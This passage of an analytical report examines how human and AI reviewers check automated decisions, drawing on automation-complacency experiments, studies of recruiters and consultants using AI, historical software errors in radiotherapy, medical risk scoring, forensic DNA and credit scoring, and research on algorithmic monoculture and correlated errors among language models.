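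These results assume, for simplicity, that a draft contains at most one important error, that the reviewer never spoils a correct draft, and that the reviewer decides on a checking time in advance. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, 0.60% of drafts still contain an error after review when the system's error rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more errors get through with the better system. With other assumptions about how searching works, checking time no longer follows the logarithm. Applying the threshold also requires knowing the error rate, and a reviewer can't be confident that the rate is below 0.85% without first checking a few hundred drafts and finding nothing wrong.

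### The price of misplaced trust

Suppose 10% of drafts contain errors, but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. The reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts still contain an error after review, instead of 0.85%. This saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the additional errors cause an average loss of 45 minutes, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft.

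Overestimating the error rate does much less harm than underestimating it by the same factor. A reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is spends 11.5 extra minutes checking but catches more errors, so the net loss is 7 minutes. In general, a reviewer who divides the true error rate by *m* loses κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes a draft, as long as the reviewer still checks a little. A reviewer who isn't sure how good the system is should therefore assume that it is worse than it seems.

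Employers may well reward checking too little, the more harmful mistake, because they see the time saved right away, while the errors appear later, often in another department. According to Lijo, the professional tasks in GDPval, a 2025 study by OpenAI, took an expert 404 minutes on average. The model GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and reviewing it took 109 minutes. Once a system does the drafting, nearly all the remaining work is checking, which makes it tempting to skip.

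Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on AI reviewers, which are easier to control than people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received briefs that each contained nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and it could look up the figures one at a time in the original reports. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each wrong figure that reached the client as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

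In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it checked every brief at least partly and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs, about three-quarters of the faulty ones, reached the client with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the instructions, the false 3% rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

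The reviewer missed errors only in briefs where it never looked at a line that would have exposed the mistake. In all 20 cases where it did look at such a line, it corrected the figure. The false record made the reviewer check less but had no visible effect on how well it judged what it saw.

It didn't help when Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. In another part of the study, a reviewer that received no information about the drafter checked every line of all 20 briefs. An employer may therefore get more checking by withholding a system's record than by telling reviewers to be sceptical of it, at least if the reviewers are AI models.

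One of the formula's predictions, that checking should increase gradually with the error rate, did poorly in a separate test, where 96% of reviews involved looking up either none or all of the nine figures. The experiment is also small, used one model whose costs were written into its instructions, and provides no direct evidence about people.

### Whose time and whose errors

So far the reviewer has borne all 600 minutes lost to an escaped error. Suppose instead that a different department deals with complaints, so the reviewer bears only 60 of those minutes. The threshold becomes 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, and the reviewer has no reason to check a system that gets one draft in twelve wrong. If the employer also requires a written justification for every override, which raises the time a correction takes from 10 minutes to 40, the threshold rises to 25%.

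This complicates the earlier suggestion that an employer could restrict overrides and still have people read the decisions. If corrections are troublesome to make, reviewers have less reason to look for errors. An employer who discourages overrides for the sake of consistency may therefore cause the same number of reviewers to read less.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same conflict of interest. A worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, and how carefully to check the result. The worker judges the system's quality correctly, so any harm comes from incentives alone.

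A simple case, based on the values in the paper's illustration, shows how this happens. A worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65% right. Doing a task by hand takes the worker 3 units of effort. Getting it right is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. A worker who gives the task to the AI and doesn't check it saves 3 units of effort and loses 1.4 units from the 10-point drop in accuracy (10% of 14), so not checking is the sensible choice for the worker. The employer loses 2.6 units from the same drop and gets back only 0.9, because it bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort.

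Now suppose the AI had started out getting only 50% of tasks right. The worker would have lost 3.5 units by relying on it, so they would have done the work by hand, with 75% accuracy. Improving the AI from 50% to 65% therefore makes the finished work worse. The worker also switches suddenly, from doing everything by hand when the AI gets 53% of tasks right to giving everything to the AI when it gets 54% right.

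This assumes a worker who is too slow at spotting errors for checking to be worth the effort. A colleague who spots them more easily would give the task to the AI and check the result, and could get back to about 75% with much less effort than by hand. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI helps employers most with workers who are good at checking, and can make others less useful than before. An employer might see no sign of this beforehand, because checking someone else's work takes a different skill from doing the task by hand.

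### Watching the gauges

Saving effort can explain much of why people check a dependable system less, even if their attention never lapses. The classic evidence that attention does lapse comes from flight simulators and ordinary automation, not AI.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three tasks at once on a computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated system that watched four gauges. There were 16 gauge faults every ten minutes. The automation usually detected and corrected the fault. When it didn't, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also told them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch its failures.

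For half the participants, the automation caught a constant share of faults, either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups started out about equally good at catching failures, but the constant group did significantly worse from the second ten-minute block onwards. Detection in the alternating group rose above 80% after the fourth block, while in the constant group it stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

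In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes, people were again much worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently in both cases.

That contrast fits both explanations. An economizer with nothing else to do would watch the gauges, because watching them takes no time from other work. With two other tasks, every look at the gauges takes time from the joystick and the fuel, so someone who has also been told to concentrate on those tasks could reasonably neglect the gauges.

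Two other results are harder to explain by economy. In the 1992 experiment, people with constantly poor automation had seven failures to catch every ten minutes, while those with constantly good automation had two. By the checking formula, the first group should have watched the gauges more, but the two groups didn't differ significantly, and only changes in reliability mattered.

If people neglected the gauges to save time for their other tasks, they should have done better at those tasks. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) looked for this trade-off in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* and found no evidence of it. Six people used automation with a constant reliability of 87.5%, and another six used automation that alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. The constant group again missed more failures, even though the researchers had moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, so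 the earlier result was not simply due to the gauges being at the edge of people's vision.

These groups are small, however. If the 1992 participants were evenly divided, only about six people had constantly poor automation, and a comparison that small could easily miss a real difference. The failure to find gains in the other tasks is weak evidence for the same reason. The participants in the 1997 study weren't pilots either, but a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found automation complacency in experts as well as beginners, again when several tasks competed for attention. It also found that simple practice did not cure it.

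The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to let a decision aid replace one's own judgement. Unlike the statistical bias discussed earlier, this is a habit of the person. It leads to errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the aid raised no alarm, and errors of commission, such as following the aid's wrong advice. The review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. If that is right, adding a second reviewer may help less than expected.

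### Constant reliability and consistent output

The gauge experiments varied whether the automation's reliability was constant, so they don't show that giving consistent answers makes people less attentive. Constant reliability means that a system gets the same share of cases right in each period, which is different from giving the same answer to the same case. The constant automation in the simulator missed two faults in every ten minutes, but participants could not predict which two.

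A system can have consistent answers or steady accuracy without having both. A language model that changes its answers at random may still be right 90% of the time every week. A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same claim, but its accuracy can fall sharply when a new kind of claim arrives. If varying reliability keeps people alert, a consistent system whose accuracy changes with the mix of claims might do so too.

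It would do so only if they could see the change. In the simulator, a failure appeared as a drifting pointer, which returned to the centre at once when the person pressed the right key. A claims reviewer whose system has just become worse sees another batch of plausible answers. Tan et al. call this silent reliability degradation, meaning that people get no notice of the change and have to infer it from a few scattered errors while they work. So a system with consistent output may seem constantly reliable to its reviewers even when it isn't, and their attention probably depends on how reliable it seems.

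### Rare errors

A dependable system also makes errors rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), which Lijo cites as the source of the low-prevalence effect. Much important checking involves rare targets. In the Stockholm screening study described earlier, the readers between them found cancer in only about 5 of every 1,000 women.

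Both explanations can account for this effect too. Someone who expects to find nothing gives up sooner, which is the right choice under the checking formula. They may also look straight at a target without noticing it. Raising the penalty for a miss would separate these causes. If people then searched for longer and found the rare targets, they had been limiting their search to save effort.

Either way, reviewers catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it improves, so halving its error rate may reduce the number of missed errors by much less than half. An employer who estimates a reviewer's skill while the system still makes many errors will therefore overestimate the share that the same reviewer will catch later. Lijo's experiment can't show whether AI reviewers have this weakness, because almost none of the drafts contained an error at the lowest error rates.

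The rarity of failures doesn't explain the results of the gauge experiments, though, since people whose automation was consistently poor had far more failures to find and were not measurably better at finding them.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known test of whether good AI makes people careless is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. The recruiters judged from each résumé whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a set level. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about 40 dollars on average, and a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

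Dell'Acqua randomly divided them into four groups. One had no AI. The other three received recommendations from a system that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that reported the true answer. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was supposed to be. They practised on 12 résumés, with feedback, and the results come from the other 32. The table excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

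| Recruiters' AI | Correct decisions | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua's headline finding is that recruiters made better decisions with the worse of the two imperfect systems. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, which chance could easily explain (a p-value of about 0.5). The gap was larger on a ten-point score that also reflected recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline statistically significant. The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% system.

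Recruiters with the 85% system took about as long as those with no AI. If they had been paying less attention, they should have been faster. It is at least as accurate to say that the weaker system made people work harder, perhaps because they spent time deciding whether to believe it. Those using it took longer but didn't clearly click more often to reveal parts of a résumé.

The group whose AI was always right neither saved effort nor drifted into agreement, which is a problem for both explanations. Their instructions said that the AI's recommendations were correct in more than 99% of cases, and they could check this in eight practice rounds. They could have copied every recommendation, finished in minutes and earned the full bonus. Instead they trusted the system too little, spending 19 seconds on each résumé and rejecting about 15% of the recommendations, all of which were correct.

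In a related objection, Collins (2024) argues in *Human-AI collaboration* that an employer who wants good decisions should remove the recruiters instead of trying to keep them attentive. The 85%-accurate system working alone would have beaten every group except the one with perfect AI. Recruiters who had its help were only 74% accurate, and those with the 75% system added almost nothing to its accuracy.

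The objection is convincing for this task. Recruiters who got 72% right unaided could add little to a system that got 85% right from similar information, and if they had tried harder, they would probably have made more bad overrides. The objection applies less well where reviewers have information the system lacks, as the staff at the child-protection hotline did. The recruiters in the experiment had no such advantage, because they were told to ignore everything except mathematics and had no references to call or applicants to meet.

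Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. The descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so nobody can tell whether recruiters were responding to the percentage or the wording. If it was the wording, an employer could change how much people check by describing the system differently.

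The paper's theory is about saving effort, despite its title. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter can either make an effort and be certain of the right answer or simply follow the AI. The recruiter follows the AI whenever its recommendation leaves little doubt. A useless AI therefore leads to perfect decisions, because the recruiter always does the work. A perfect AI also leads to perfect decisions, but any AI in between leads to some mistakes. The model assumes that people who make the effort get the right answer, but the recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

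### People working with language models

More recent studies have let people use language models in realistic work. Lijo reanalyses several of them, including an experiment with management consultants that Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2026. For one part of the experiment, the researchers deliberately chose a business problem that looked ordinary but GPT-4 handled badly.

Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% reached the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. A third group, which had GPT-4 and an introduction to using it well, was the fastest, at 26.2 minutes, and the least accurate, at 60.0%. The introduction may have made them overconfident on this problem. Lijo calculated that using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

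One would expect this pattern from people who trust a system too much, but also from people who correctly judged that a wrong answer in an experiment would do little harm. Lijo points out that the published results can't separate the two explanations, and that a study could do so by varying the stakes or by telling participants how often the model gets this kind of problem wrong.

People sometimes take more time when they use AI. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who could use GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case than those who couldn't, and their reasoning scored 6.5% higher. The model apparently gave them more to think about, and the weaker system may have done the same for Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

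People can sensibly check a system less only if they know roughly how reliable it is, and everyday use may not teach them that. In a 2025 study by the research organization METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. They misjudged the effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, even though they experienced it directly. An error rate is harder to judge, because the errors that matter are the ones nobody noticed.

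Huang and colleagues cite other studies in which people relied on AI more for harder and less predictable tasks, even when it was less accurate on them. People also tended to check less under time pressure and mental load, when failures were most likely. Someone trying to save effort on checking, with accurate beliefs about the AI, would rely on it less for the harder tasks, at least if checking them took no longer.

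### Weighing the two explanations

Neither explanation covers every case. When people review documents one at a time, the wish to save effort is the more likely cause of light checking. Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people did weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what was at stake, and in the simulator people with only one task caught failures well. When people supervise a system while doing other work, failing attention probably contributes too, since the gauge watchers missed failures without doing measurably better on their other tasks. Many reviewers also base their decisions about saving effort on false beliefs, so they spend too little time checking or, like the recruiters with perfect AI, too much.

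Either motive for adopting AI, savings or consistency, could reduce checking. An employer who wants savings is likely to give reviewers a second job or a larger quota, and attention fails under those conditions. An employer who wants consistency can leave reviewers with one job, but it makes overrides unwelcome, which gives them less reason to check. It isn't clear which employer would get less checking from the same number of reviewers.

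The formula also leaves out that reviewers learn the error rate by checking, so when they check less, they are less likely to notice a change in it. The reviewer in the earlier example, who spends 0.8 minutes on each draft because 1% of them contain errors, finds about 1.5 errors in every 1,000 drafts. If an update raises the error rate to 10%, the reviewer finds about 15, a visible increase but one that could be overlooked in a busy month. A reviewer who stopped checking because only 0.5% of drafts contained errors finds none before or after the update.

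## Which failures go unnoticed when decisions are uniform

Organizations often discover an error because two people answered the same question differently. A claimant appeals and a second official calculates a different figure, or a handler takes over a colleague's file and finds a sum that makes no sense. A uniform system gives the same answer whoever asks, so reviewers don't discover its errors this way, however much time and attention they have.

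### How disagreement exposes errors

Suppose two people separately decide the same 10,000 yes-or-no cases. Each is wrong in 10% of them, and their errors are independent, so one person's error doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. They disagree in 18% of cases (10% × 90%, counted once for each person). Each disagreement contains exactly one error, because there are only two possible answers. If the office settles every disagreement correctly, the only errors left are in the 1% of cases (10% × 10%) where both people are wrong. Nobody flags these 100 errors, because both people gave the same answer.

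Now suppose a model is wrong in the same 5% of cases every time. It makes half as many errors as either person, but running it twice produces no disagreements, so all 500 of its errors go unflagged, five times as many as with the two people.

Disagreement also helps the office estimate how many errors it has missed. Suppose the two people disagree in 18% of cases, and the office assumes that they are equally accurate and usually right. It can then solve 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.18 to find that each is wrong in 10% of cases, and both in about 1%. The office can't estimate the model's error rate this way, because the model would agree with itself however often it was wrong.

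The comparison is a little unfair to the model, though, because most offices have only one person decide each case, and that person's 1,000 errors would be just as hard to spot. In both cases, the errors go unnoticed because there is no second decision to compare with the first. If the office pairs the model with one person who decides without seeing its answer, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 14% of cases and are both wrong in only 0.5%. This leaves half as many unflagged errors as pairing two people.

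Real colleagues' errors are seldom independent, because they learned from the same manual and some cases mislead everyone. Shared mistakes increase the number of errors nobody flags and also lead the office to underestimate it. Suppose that when one person in the example is wrong, the other is also wrong 50% of the time, instead of 10%. Both would then be wrong in 5% of cases, and the pair would leave as many errors unflagged as the model. But they would disagree in only 10% of cases, so an office using the calculation above would estimate the missed errors at 0.3% rather than 5%.

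An office also won't settle every disagreement correctly. If the person who settles them is wrong 10% of the time, 2.8% of all cases are decided wrongly, which is still better than the model. The pair loses its advantage if that person gets more than about 22% of the disagreements wrong. This is quite possible, because disputed cases tend to be difficult.

Both assumptions failed at the Edinburgh Cancer Centre in September 2015. A radiographer calculated a radiation dose by hand and got double the correct figure, according to the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment*. A second radiographer arrived at the same wrong answer. A checking program then warned that the manual calculations were 100% too high, but the report found that the warning did not lead staff to rethink them.

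When a language model's answers vary from run to run, rerunning a case will reveal some of its errors, but not errors it repeats every time.

### What becomes harder to see, and what becomes easier

Uniform decisions don't hide every kind of failure. The table sorts eight kinds, using invented examples from a benefits office.

| Failure | Example | Effect of uniform decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule for everyone | The system counts an exempt payment as income | Harder to see: no correctly decided claim exists for comparison |
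| Neglected subgroup | Self-employed claimants get too little | Harder: no handler who knows such claims gets them right |
| Wrong target | The system predicts which claimants will complain, not which claims are wrong | Harder: it scores well on its own measure |
| Outdated inputs | The system uses last year's rents | Harder: every claim is out of date in the same way |
| No signs of doubt | A wrong explanation reads as well as a right one | Harder: nothing prompts a second look |
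| Sudden drift | Approvals fall after an update | Easier: the earlier results were steady |
| Isolated slip | One file loses a page | Easier: the result differs from those of matching claims |
| Reproducible fault | Hyphenated surnames cause a refusal | Easier: a tester can repeat it at will |

When several people decide similar claims, usually only some of them adopt a mistaken rule. Neighbours in the same circumstances then get different payments, and one of them complains. If everyone gets the same wrong payment, neighbours who compare payments are reassured that theirs are correct.

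AI decisions also lack signs of doubt. A clerk who doesn't understand a claim often gives a vague explanation or writes a query in the margin, and supervisors learn to look for these signs. In *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, Farrell (2026) argues that with AI, confidence no longer indicates correctness, and that everything looks excellent, so reviewers struggle to find the parts that need scrutiny.

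Sudden changes are easier to see when decisions are uniform because results vary less from week to week. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims a week and approves 60% of them on average. Under a uniform system, the weekly approval rate varies only because of chance differences between claimants, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If a changing rota of strict and lenient staff adds variation with a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined standard deviation is about 3.4. A fault that cuts the approval rate by 5 points is more than three standard deviations from the average under the uniform system. With the staff, it is only about one and a half, so it would look like normal weekly variation.

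Uniform decisions make some failures harder to see in daily work but easier to find with a deliberate test. An office could put 50 invented self-employed claimants through the system in an afternoon and learn how it treats all of them. To learn the same about 30 handlers, the office would have to test each one, probably more than once.

### Four errors in older software

Four well-documented cases give this sorting a rough test. None of them involved modern AI.

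From 1982 to 1991, the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary gave cancer patients too little radiation. The hospital's new computer made a necessary adjustment to each dose, but staff had been told it did not, so they made the adjustment again by hand, according to Digital Health's *CMO flags up issues with computerised radiotherapy*. UK government guidance on radiotherapy safety also attributes the error to a lack of procedures for accepting a new planning system into use, and reports that 1,045 patients received doses 5% to 30% too low.

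An inquiry concluded that the error may have contributed to dozens of deaths, according to the Roanoke Times' *Computer Error Blamed for Cancer Deaths* (1993). The hospital disputed that it had caused harm. The Independent's *pounds 2m for victims of cancer blunder* reports that 95 victims and relatives eventually settled for £2 million.

QRISK2 is a formula that British family doctors use to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. One version ran inside SystmOne, a patient-records program made by TPP. Medical records store diagnoses as codes, and the program has to match these codes to the risk factors in the formula. In April 2016 TPP identified errors in the matching, and scores since 2009 may have been wrong, according to a letter published by Pulse. The UK medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), said the errors could make the risk look too high or too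 low, and that the overall danger to patients was small. Up to 270,000 patients were affected, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016).

The formula was sound, so a doctor who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details, or used the online version, got a correct score. For about seven years, then, any doctor could have exposed the error by calculating an affected patient's score both ways.

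STRmix helps forensic laboratories interpret DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not. The developers' statement, STRmix (2016), describes two coding faults in early versions. An outside laboratory found the first, a very minor one, by repeating calculations by hand. Queensland Health, a user, reported the second in December 2014, and the developers issued a fix within a week.

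The second fault affected only certain samples that analysts had attributed to three or four people. Among about 17,000 calculations, South Australia's forensic laboratory found 15 affected ones where the correction favoured the defendant. New Zealand's ESR institute identified 7 profiles among about 3,700 that needed review. The largest change among the reissued South Australian results was a drop in the ratio from about 13 million to about 500,000. The developers reported no evidence of wrongful matches or retrials in Australasia, though they had an interest in the matter.

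The US consumer finance regulator found that Equifax, one of the three largest US credit reporting companies, put test code into live service on one of its servers on 17 March 2022 (CFPB, 2025). Some models then calculated facts about borrowers, such as whether they had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. More than 600,000 people got scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

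Equifax found the error itself, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024). Equifax's *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed* dates the fix to 6 April, while the CFPB dates it to 8 April. But National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) reports that in late May the company was still telling lenders that about 12% of scores might be wrong. In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026).

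| Case | Cause | Duration | Number affected | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Staffordshire | Staff repeated an adjustment the computer had made | 1982–1991 | 1,045 patients | Not firmly established |
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | Wrong matching of diagnosis codes | 2009–2016 | Up to 270,000 patients | The supplier |
| STRmix, second fault | Coding fault in rare types of sample | Until December 2014 | 15 of about 17,000 calculations; 7 of about 3,700 profiles | A user |
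| Equifax | Test code in live service | Three weeks in 2022 | Over 600,000 people scored at least 10 points too low | The company |

The cases fit this sorting fairly well. The North Staffordshire error began with the new computer, and the QRISK2 error also seems to have been there from the start. Neither system had earlier correct results for comparison, and both errors lasted for years. Equifax's error began in a system that was already working, and it lasted three weeks.

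A radiotherapy accident in Exeter fits the same pattern. On 12 February 1988, the Royal Devon and Exeter hospital fitted a new radiation source and mistakenly set the machine to give 25% too much radiation. Staff who dealt with the patients brought the error to light on 12 July, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (1988). All 207 patients treated in those five months got the overdose, making the error as uniform as the one in North Staffordshire. The error's direction may explain its faster discovery as well as its timing does. Too much radiation causes injuries that staff can see, while too little allows some cancers to return, which also happens to patients who get the right dose.

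STRmix is a difficult case because its fault was reproducible but very rare. The software uses random sampling, so its results vary slightly from run to run. The developers say that most of the changes in the reissued South Australian results were close to this normal variation, which helped to hide a systematic error. Users outside the company exposed STRmix's faults. A corrected fault can also return. STRmix's list of known faults includes one that the developers fixed and then accidentally reintroduced in later versions while making the code more efficient.

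These four cases include only errors that somebody found. Others may still be occurring, or may have ended unnoticed when someone replaced the software, and nobody can count them. Nobody can count the undetected mistakes that a whole staff shares, either. The cases therefore can't show how common such errors are, or whether software produces more of them than people do.

### When many organizations use one model

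A person wrongly refused by one organization can often try another, and if the second accepts them, the first may learn that it was wrong. This second opinion disappears in a monoculture, where every organization uses the same model. Researchers call the opposite arrangement polyculture.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 how monoculture can leave everyone worse off even when the shared model is better than the ones it replaces. Hedden and Raghavan summarize the argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). Two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate public one. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the public algorithm whatever the other does, yet they hire better people on average if both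 use their own.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. Each pair of candidates that an algorithm puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 for the private algorithms and 0.46 for the public one. The public algorithm puts the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, against 57.1% for a private one, so each firm gains by switching to the public algorithm. But if both switch, their two hires are worth 2.472 in total on average, compared with 2.483 if neither does. When the shared ranking puts the worst candidate in the top two, one firm is certain to hire that person, whereas a second, independent ranking might have prevented the mistake.

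The loss in this example is under half a percent, and it disappears if the public algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. The model proves that sharing a better algorithm can do harm, but it gives little reason to expect much harm.

In 2022, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman objected on moral grounds to every employer applying the same arbitrary rule, because the people it turns away may find no work at all. When only one employer uses the rule, the damage is limited because those people can apply elsewhere. Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* describes how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they were all using the same hiring algorithm. It seemed to mark people down for a mental health condition. In later work, Creel proposes that firms add some randomness to their screening so that the same applicants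 don't fail everywhere.

### The case for monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan reject most of these objections, although Raghavan helped start the debate. Their main reply is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten go without under any system. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all. Even if two firms use the same ranking, the first firm's runner-up is at the top of the second firm's list once the top candidate has taken a job. With separate rankings, a candidate could be second on every firm's list and still get no job.

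A group can lose out under polyculture without every algorithm ranking it last, so monoculture isn't always worse for a group, even if one algorithm is far more likely to be biased against it than all 90 are. Hedden and Raghavan show that the comparison depends on what we know about the algorithms. If we know nothing, each group is equally likely to be shut out under either system. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, monoculture is worse. If none is, monoculture can't shut out a whole group, but polyculture still could by bad luck.

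Critics also fear that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless every year, but this can also happen when firms rank candidates differently. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still jobless. With a shared algorithm, a change in who comes last always changes who is left out.

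Another objection is that fairness requires giving everyone some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this when candidates differ in merit, but they also argue that even if it were true, a certain outcome could be fairer than a random one. If the fair chances for two people were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first for certain would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

Hedden and Raghavan concede that polyculture, in which firms use different algorithms, has an advantage in information. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg have shown that if many firms use equally accurate algorithms with independent errors, the chance that only the best candidates get hired approaches 100% as the number of firms grows. Firms with different algorithms also try more kinds of candidates, so they learn more about whom they were wrong to reject. Hedden and Raghavan answer that all the firms could share one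 algorithm that combines the separate ones. They argue that it would do at least as well and often better, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

Hedden and Raghavan's defence is convincing for hiring, where places are limited. It is weaker for decisions without a fixed quota, such as who qualifies for a benefit, or who gets a loan from a bank that lends to anyone above a set score. They accept that with fixed thresholds more people succeed under polyculture, but regard the extra jobs this implies as unrealistic, whereas extra loans are quite realistic. Suppose five lenders each refuse 5% of good borrowers by mistake and accept 5% of bad ones. If they share a model, 5% of good borrowers can't get a loan anywhere. Under polyculture, if their errors are independent, almost every good borrower gets a loan, but so do 23% of bad ones, at the lenders' expense, because a bad borrower needs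 only one lender to make a mistake.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect under monoculture, because outcomes follow directly from one ranking instead of the interaction of many. That is true for an auditor who can test the algorithm. But a rejected applicant can't test it, and under monoculture has no acceptance from another firm to suggest that the first decision was wrong.

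### How far language models share mistakes

Firms might avoid monoculture by renting language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this would help. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

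Models from the same company agreed more than others did. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, comparing two models will catch a smaller share of their errors as the models improve. Models are also commonly used to grade other models, and a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that this led graders to overrate models less accurate than themselves.

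They also simulated a market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank real résumés for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. But random ranking is an odd standard for hiring, because if every firm had ranked the applicants perfectly, their rankings would have been identical and 75% would have got no interview. The 20% figure therefore shows that the models rank applicants similarly, but not that they make the same mistakes.

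Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they should agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while on the other half each is right 60% of the time, independently. Each still scores 80% overall, but both are wrong on 8% of questions, twice the baseline, even though the models are unrelated.

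When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The models may share no mistakes beyond what hard questions explain, but the adjustment could also hide shared mistakes, because the only way to tell which questions are hard is to see which ones models get wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look difficult. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement among them disappeared, and it reappeared as models from other companies were added. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure when all the models being compared make the same mistakes. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

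For an office that wants to catch errors, the extent of the agreement matters more than its cause. In the example above, a second model misses 8% of cases instead of 4%, whether the models agree because they share training or because the questions are hard. The cause matters when the office chooses a remedy, because a model with different training could help with a shared blind spot but probably not with questions that are hard for every model.

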